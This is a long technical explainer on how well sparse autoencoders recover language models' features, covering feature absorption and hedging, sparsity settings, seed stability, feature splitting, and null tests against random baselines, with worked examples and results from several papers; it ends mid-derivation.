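When features depend on one another, a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the right one, even if the right one would fit perfectly. Feature absorption is the best-known case, and it can be worked through by hand.

Suppose the word "snake" activates two model features, "starts with s" and "snake", each with a strength of 1. Their directions, **s** and **k**, are perpendicular and have length 1, so the activation is **s** + **k**. An SAE with both directions in its dictionary can reconstruct this activation exactly using two units, each with a value of 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2.

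Replacing **k** in the dictionary with the merged direction (**s** + **k**)/√2, which also has length 1, lowers the penalty to 1.41, because a single unit with a value of √2 then reproduces "snake" just as exactly. The dictionary still needs **s** for words such as "sun", but the unit for **s** now has to stay off for "snake".

The encoder can do this with one weighted sum per unit. The first unit measures the amount of **s** minus the amount of **k**, which is 1 − 0 = 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake". The merged unit measures √2 times the amount of **k**, which is 0 on "sun" and √2 on "snake". The dictionary is no larger than before and still reconstructs both words perfectly, but its "starts with s" feature no longer activates on "snake". TopK similarly rewards merging, even without the L1 penalty, because the merged code leaves one of the K units free to represent something else.

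Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the SAE learned a merged direction for the pair, and its latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

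They then looked at public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One feature in layer 3 fired on most words beginning with "s", but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the model's "starts with s" direction as the first feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the model had to name the word's first letter, switching off the "short" feature affected the answer far more than switching off any other feature. This effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with s" part from the feature's direction.

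The same study found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, but changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. In the "snake" example, the first unit measures **s** − **k** but adds back **s**. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such mismatches between encoder and decoder could help identify which features fall under which others, though they note that a mismatch could have other causes.

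Absorption makes individual features unreliable, and people who use SAEs usually work with individual features. No information is lost, since the sum of the features still contains the right amount of "starts with s". But if a feature for deception stayed off for one kind of deception, the gap would be hard to notice and could matter a lot.

### Too few units, or too few active at once

The pressure to be sparse causes absorption. Another error, *feature hedging*, is caused by the reconstruction loss when the dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer units than there are true features merges parts of correlated features, and that the merging is worse in narrower SAEs.

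Suppose there are two features at right angles but only one unit to represent them. Half of the activations contain only the first feature and are at (1, 0), and the other half contain both and are at (1, 1). If the unit's direction is (1, 0), which is correct for the first feature, its squared error is 0 on half of the data and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the direction to about (0.85, 0.53) lowers the average error to 0.19, so the direction that fits the data better matches neither feature.

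It is almost certain that dictionaries for real models are too small and that the models' features are correlated, so some hedging is hard to avoid. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption.

The same kind of mixing can happen in a dictionary of the right size if the L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial data from 50 features, all at right angles to each other, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still recovered many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every recovered feature was a mixture.

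This happens because the correct dictionary no longer has the lowest error. An SAE built from the true features and allowed only 5 active units had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its wrong directions, had an error of 2.73. In a smaller experiment with five features, training started from the correct dictionary, but with the L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, the SAE moved away from that dictionary.

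Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with opposite signs. A feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Steering with it would then also push the model away from Harry Potter, and that push may not correspond to anything the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is partly why steering with SAE features often gives disappointing results.

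It also undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at each sparsity. In the experiment with 50 features, this comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11.

A wrong L0 can be at least partly corrected. Mixed features have parts in common, so their directions overlap more. The average overlap in the artificial data was lowest at the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values of L0 and comparing the overlap. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of SAE features also detected known concepts best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is probably too low.

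The measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one, because the overlap can be nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some features in a Gemma SAE seemed to be getting cleaner while others were getting more mixed, so there may be no single value that suits them all. An SAE that started training with too high an L0 still found the right features after the researchers lowered it to the correct value, but one that started too low never fully recovered.

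### A larger test with correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one public benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are much more common than others, and features are weakly correlated throughout. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature can occur only if a more general one does, and only one of several siblings can be present at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be siblings under "animal". The SAEs were deliberately given too few units, 4,096, because the researchers expect every SAE for a real model to have too few.

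The researchers tested how well each SAE unit predicted whether its closest true feature was present. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs, the best type, scored about 0.88. For comparison, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to detect one chosen feature from labelled examples. The probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that a simple weighted sum could read. The SAEs had a harder task because they had to find the features without labels, though they are designed to do this.

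*Matching Pursuit* SAEs, which choose their units one after another, much as in the calculation with 20 random directions, had the best reconstruction of all the types but learned some of the worst features. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but identified the features less well, because their more thorough search made them better at fitting interference.

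The Matryoshka result suggests that changing the training objective can partly fix this problem. A small part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so it has to keep general features that apply to many activations. The more specific units come later. In the "snake" example, "starts with s" would belong in the small part and have to fire on "snake" too, because the specific unit for "snake" isn't available there. Matryoshka SAEs had relatively poor explained variance, so the standard comparison would have ranked them low.

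It's less clear that Matryoshka is the best choice in general. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings and got nearly the opposite ranking. With 100 active units, the average similarity between the true features and their closest matches was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four types. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, used a modified training loss for Matryoshka, and measured the SAEs at other values of L0. Each ranking may be right for its own settings, but there is no good evidence yet that any one type recovers features best across all settings.

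Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. The benchmark supports the first part of this conclusion, because SAEs fail there even though the hypothesis is true. A failure on a real model therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis. But the hypothesis could still be wrong for real models, and then a better SAE would solve only part of the problem. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly these are correlated, and that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to include in the benchmark.

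### Which errors should count

Squared error also depends on the scale of each direction in the activation. At the end of a language model, a linear map called the *readout* turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. It amplifies some directions much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, then for an SAE that has to rebuild the scores, a mistake in the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as an equal mistake in the second.

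In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) undid this amplification before training the SAE. The change is reversible, so the SAE gets the same information either way. On artificial data in which the strongest amplification was 100 times the weakest, the average similarity between the recovered and true directions rose from 0.506 to 0.913.

Undoing the amplification doesn't always improve recovery. It helped in this experiment, where Xiao and Wilson generated the features first and amplified them afterwards. When they generated the features in the amplified coordinates instead, undoing the amplification reduced the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. Recovery was best when the SAE worked in the coordinates in which the features had been generated.

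Changing only the weights in the loss, as Cui and colleagues' remedy does, gave part of the benefit of undoing the amplification altogether. In a separate comparison, it raised the similarity from 0.484 to 0.628, while undoing the amplification raised it to 0.818. When only the loss changed, the encoder still received distorted inputs.

Xiao and Wilson also trained a simple formula to predict, from measurable properties of the artificial data, whether undoing the amplification would help. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all 36 new cases. On real language models, where the measure was how well features detected known labels, it was less accurate than always predicting no difference.

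For a real model, nobody knows which coordinates the features arise in, so Xiao and Wilson could measure reconstruction but not recovery. They compared SAEs on three small language models in 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity. Undoing the amplification gave a better reconstruction of the original activation in all 18, but a worse reconstruction of the output scores in 17. In all 18, they could detect the labels better with one chosen coordinate of the activation than with one chosen feature from the SAEs trained without the amplification.

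## Do repeated runs and larger dictionaries find the same features?

Even without a list of a real model's true features, researchers can train a second SAE and compare it with the first. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the *seed*. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed shouldn't change which ones the SAE finds. If a small dictionary has found some of the model's features, a larger one should find those and more.

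Studies of GPT-2 in 2024 found that two runs shared more than 90% of their features, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed. The SAEs with 90% agreement were fairly small and used ReLU. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement among larger SAEs, most of which used TopK.

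### Matching features from two runs

An SAE's units are in no particular order, so researchers comparing two runs first have to match their features. Feature 1,817 in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, for example, had nearly the same direction as feature 66 in another, and both fired on adverbs such as "often". Researchers usually find such pairs by calculating the cosine similarity between directions and then applying the *Hungarian algorithm*, which gives every feature exactly one partner and maximizes the total similarity.

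Maximising total similarity can separate a feature from its nearest neighbour. Suppose features A and B from one run have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature C from the other run, and 0.6 and 0.1 with feature D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.4. The algorithm therefore pairs A with D, although A is more similar to C. This rarely matters in practice, and Paulo and Belrose got almost the same results by taking each feature's nearest neighbour.

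Whether repeated runs find the same features depends partly on the threshold for a match. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But matched features can still differ a lot, because at 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

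Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the share of features counted as the same depends on the matching rule. They compared an SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, matching features first by encoder weights and then by decoder directions. Both methods gave the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also had similarities above 0.7. The looser rule seems too loose, since one pair with a similarity of about 0.5 matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of features above 0.7, and the share that also match both ways.

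### How often a feature comes back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They applied the strict rule, which counts a feature as shared only if it has the same partner both ways and similarities of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

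The similarities formed a high group and a low group, so most features had either a close counterpart or none. Features without a counterpart were harder to label on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on odd characters inside longer words.

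Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the features in any one of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have been missing from all eight. So some features must recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. If someone searches a dictionary for a deception feature, for example, and doesn't find one, another seed might still have produced it.

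In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. Roughly half of the features were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

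Paulo and Belrose found less agreement, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Their figures of 42% and 30% come from larger dictionaries trained on MLPs in other models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

GPT-2's predictions depended more on stable features than on unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much its predictions worsened. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still did little damage, much less than deleting the stable ones. Seed dependence therefore probably matters less for a rough overall account of GPT-2 than for the study of rare behaviour.

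Stable and unstable features also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable features' labels and 32% of the stable features' labels. Typical unstable features fired on words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fired on "no longer" and similar phrases, or on words about peace and calm.

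With longer training, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but their reconstructions were worse, with an explained variance of 0.83–0.86 compared with 0.89 for the main TopK SAE.

### Different directions in the same space

A feature that doesn't come back may still be part of something that does. Suppose one run finds three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run finds these:

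(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Each set has three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the two sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so under the 0.7 rule the two runs have no features in common. If both sets fit the activations about equally well, the seed determines which one the SAE finds.

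Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. In their SAEs, the unstable directions filled 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, while an equal number of stable directions filled about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. The runs therefore recover a similar subspace, but this is less useful than recovering the same features, because a subspace of 450 or more dimensions has no label and finding it again doesn't show which directions inside it the model uses.

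Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the explanation could work on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them placed in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. The directions they learned for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly reproducible. All 100 features were real, so an unstable feature can be a sign that the method has failed to separate real features, rather than that none exist. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises the same way.

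One remedy is to train several SAEs and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is that this method requires training many SAEs to produce one.

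### When a larger dictionary splits a feature

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary they found three features in its place: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This is called *feature splitting*.

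Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that splitting does more than add detail. Added detail alone wouldn't be much of a problem. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features can be broken down further). They tested completeness and atomicity with different methods.

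The first method, *stitching*, moves features between dictionaries of different sizes. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature mostly duplicates what the smaller SAE already had. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE had no close counterpart for 657 of the 1,536 features, so the small dictionaries were incomplete.

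Some features in the larger dictionaries also each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use one of each to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

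To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time.

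These results show that many of the directions share recognisable parts, but they are weaker evidence that the features are only combinations of such parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance, so the Einstein direction could also contain a component specific to Einstein. Some of the parts are odd. For example, a feature for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities. The meta-SAE is also subject to a sparsity constraint, so it may create combinations of its own.

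Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is likely to give canonical features, and that researchers should choose whichever size suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed list of features could exist even though SAEs keep finding different ones. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list. These directions, which they call *atoms*, are distinct enough that the activation determines which ones were added. They prove that if the texts are varied enough, any dictionary smaller than the list of atoms that reproduces every activation must use at least 2K directions for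 some activations.

Their main result, the *recovery principle*, is about dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. Number the atoms from the most common to the rarest, and let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is present. A well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The sum in brackets is the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover more atoms, starting with the most common.

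Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning could invent the word "sidewalktree", but they would then have to describe a tree on its own as "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk", which takes more effort than having separate words for the tree and the sidewalk.

The principle needs some strong assumptions. Any two atoms must sometimes occur apart, although a second theorem relaxes this for one kind of hierarchy, and the dictionary must use the correct K. The guarantee is also weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, a dictionary of 10,000 features is only certain to contain around 100 atoms, multiplied by an unknown constant. SAEs did much better than this in simulations.

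Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

- Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Its directions mostly didn't match at all, and never more than 15% did.
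- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones under them. If a general feature disappears through splitting, it should come back as the dictionary grows further.

A feature for words beginning with "a" illustrates the third prediction, which is the most surprising. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, it fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 features, these figures fell to 24% and 34%, because separate features fired on many of those words instead. With 131,072 features, they rose again to 95% and 93%. More broadly, the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering letter prefixes, places and species.

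### Shares and totals

Peng and colleagues also varied the seed. The results for the Gemini model, at a similarity of 0.7, fit both sides of the argument:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched in a second run | Share of the dictionary | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% | 48% |

As the dictionary grows, the share of features that a second run finds again falls, as Paulo and Belrose reported. But the number of such features rises from 470 to almost 18,000. A whole dictionary still can't count as the model's list of features, which was the question Paulo and Belrose asked. Different dictionaries do agree on a growing core of features in these models, which is what Peng and colleagues wanted to find out. Both results are compatible with the recovery principle, since the features added last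 are the rarest and the hardest to recover.

Leask and colleagues' evidence is harder to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' theory. Both groups agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they disagree about whether larger ones get closer to the atoms or only produce more combinations. As Leask and colleagues' dictionaries grew 128-fold, the average number of active features (L0) stayed between 35 and 44, while Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128. In Peng and colleagues' theory, a dictionary forms combinations when it has too few features or too few active at once, so the "blue square" features could result from the low L0.

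Some evidence supports this. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active features as well, the "a" feature no longer disappeared. But with the same change, the share of features in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary that persisted in all larger ones fell from 73% to 59%. Nobody knows the right K for a real model, and without an independent way to choose it, a defender of the theory can blame almost any failure on the wrong sparsity. This makes the theory less testable than the paper's title suggests.

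The choice of model also matters. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which other programs use to search for similar texts. In a language model, later layers keep computing with the residual stream, so it may hold intermediate results that have no equivalent in a finished embedding. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the share of stable features fell from 56% to 48% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, but the number of stable features rose from about 9,200 to about 31,600. In one layer of Pythia-160M, however, doubling the dictionary to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 10% to 47%, and the number of stable features hardly grew. They compared dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds, so these figures don't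 show that a small dictionary's features survive in a larger one.

### The same artefact every time

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. That would be an improvement, but high stability doesn't show that a feature is real. PCA has no random initialization, so it always returns the same directions on the same data, yet few people would conclude that the model uses those directions as its features. An SAE can also repeat the same error across seeds, as in the earlier "snake" example, where every successful run would merge "snake" with "starts with s".

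SAEs can also find the same features because they were trained with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that it used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Another group had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many still got high label scores. The stable features of the trained model therefore depend on something the model learned, not just on how the SAE was trained. However, they could reflect patterns in the text that the model represents but doesn't use in the form the SAE gives them.

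Researchers can't assume that matching features from different runs have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with different seeds on two vision models. Li removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed, compared with none when Li shuffled the matches. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but in the worst case, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed.

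## Can the standard tests tell a learned feature from a random one?

Most people who train an SAE report its scores on a few standard tests, many of them from a benchmark called SAEBench, rather than comparing it with dozens of other runs. They treat high scores as a sign that the SAE has found the model's features, which is justified only if an SAE that hasn't found them would score lower. Researchers can check this with a *null test*, by running the same test on something that can't have learned what the test is supposed to measure. If a trained SAE scores 0.90 and a random one scores 0.89, the 0.90 is almost no evidence of learning.

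*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known null test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. A scan measures so many places that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

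Researchers can run a null test on an SAE in two ways. They can randomise parts of the SAE to see whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. Or they can randomise the language model and train an SAE on it as usual, to see whether the score depends on what the model learned.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the synthetic test with 3,200 features, randomised parts of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

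- *Frozen Decoder*: the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- *Frozen Encoder*: the weights that determine what each unit responds to are random and never change. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

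The four tests were explained variance, label scores, sparse probing and causal editing. In *sparse probing*, researchers choose the feature that best separates texts with some concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measure how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. In *causal editing*, they replace some feature values for one word with those for another. After a successful edit from Paris to Tokyo, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

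The baselines scored close to the fully trained SAE on all four tests. Their explained variance was 0.79 (compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE), their label score was 0.87 (0.90), and they scored 0.69 (0.72) on sparse probing and 0.73 (0.72) on causal editing.

No single baseline did this well on everything, though. The 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, while the 0.79 and the 0.73 come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma:

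| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The two fully frozen baselines explained much less of the variance (about 0.6 at best, with JumpReLU). Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7 on the label test, where guessing gives 0.5, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder's features averaged 0.88.

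With five features, the trained SAE's probing accuracy was only five percentage points higher than the best baseline's, but the baseline made a third more errors (20% compared with 15%).

Sparse probing is easy to pass because the researchers choose the best feature from a dictionary of 73,728, and some of them will fit a concept by chance. The accuracy is real, because the classifier has to work on new examples, but a high score may only show that the dictionary is large.

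### How much the baselines had learned

The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched full training most closely, but it is also the least random of the three. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees from its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is too little to matter. They calculate that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature direction lies within that angle of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must get its scores by combining nearly random directions efficiently.

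That calculation rules out an exact match with a model feature, but not a partial one. Suppose a unit starts at the random direction **r**, and the model has a feature **f** at a right angle to it. The unit can move to

0.8**r** + 0.6**f**

This direction has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its similarity to **r** is 0.8, so the limit allows it. Its similarity to **f** is 0.6, while random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's directions can therefore include a good deal of what the SAE has learned, and the limit doesn't apply to its encoder.

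When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.69. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that these two scores hardly depend on how far the directions can move. But even the stricter limit allows a similarity of 0.31 to **f**. When the directions could not move at all, the causal editing score fell to about 0.55.

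The Frozen Decoder is also a flawed random baseline for some tests. Sparse probing and label scores depend only on when a feature fires, which is determined by the encoder, and this baseline's encoder is trained. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) confirmed this with two altered copies of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the directions, so each feature fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other was entirely random, with its threshold set to give the same L0 as the original.

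| | Trained | Directions shuffled | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Labels | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

An SAE with useless directions can therefore get full marks for labels and probing. The entirely random SAE scored lower than a trained one on all six tests that Chanin tried, so the standard tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing. But the difference can be small. Someone who assumes that guessing scores 0.5 could mistake a random SAE's 0.74 for a weak but real result.

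Causal editing has a similar problem in the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. One Llama baseline had evidently failed altogether, since it explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it leaves every other fact unchanged. Since a broken SAE scores almost as high as a trained one, the other baselines' similar scores aren't very informative.

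### A verdict on the tests or on SAEs

In the first version of their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the version accepted at ICML 2026, they conclude instead that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They now describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

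The experiment supports the second conclusion. If a partly random SAE passes a test, passing is weak evidence that a trained SAE found the right features. It isn't evidence that the trained SAE found the wrong ones, because an SAE with all the right features would pass too. The synthetic experiment is better evidence about the SAEs themselves, but only for artificial data.

Across all the layers and models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equally good, because each used only three seeds, and with so few runs a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

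Some other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes a task in which features help to match corresponding items, such as terms in different languages. The researchers stated in advance what result would count against them, then replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random encoder also did worse than the model's ordinary activations, so a large sparse code did not help by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), a survey, reports that frozen dictionaries also do worse on tests of *sparse control*, which check whether changing a few features has the same effect as swapping in the activation from a different prompt.

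Beating a random dictionary doesn't show that the SAE's training was necessary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary built from a model's readout weights, without training an SAE. On sparse probing, it kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing. This dictionary isn't random, because the model learned those weights, but the result shows that a good probing score can come from information that is already easy to find in the model.

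Tests of whether features are stable across training seeds also need a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when training compute is limited, the similarity between directions learned from different seeds can be within 1.5% of that expected between random dictionaries, even though reconstruction seems to have converged.

### SAEs on untrained models

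For the other kind of null test, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Another version was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on meaningless input, in which every token got a new set of random numbers each time it appeared.

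Labels for the control did about as well as guessing. Labels for the random-weight models did much better, and at the largest model size they scored about as well as labels for the trained model. The gap between random-weight and trained models was wider at the smallest sizes. Explained variance was also often similar for the two.

A network with random weights can produce features that are easy to label because it doesn't destroy the information in its input. Suppose the input to a layer combines two directions with strengths z₁ and z₂, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W:

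W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

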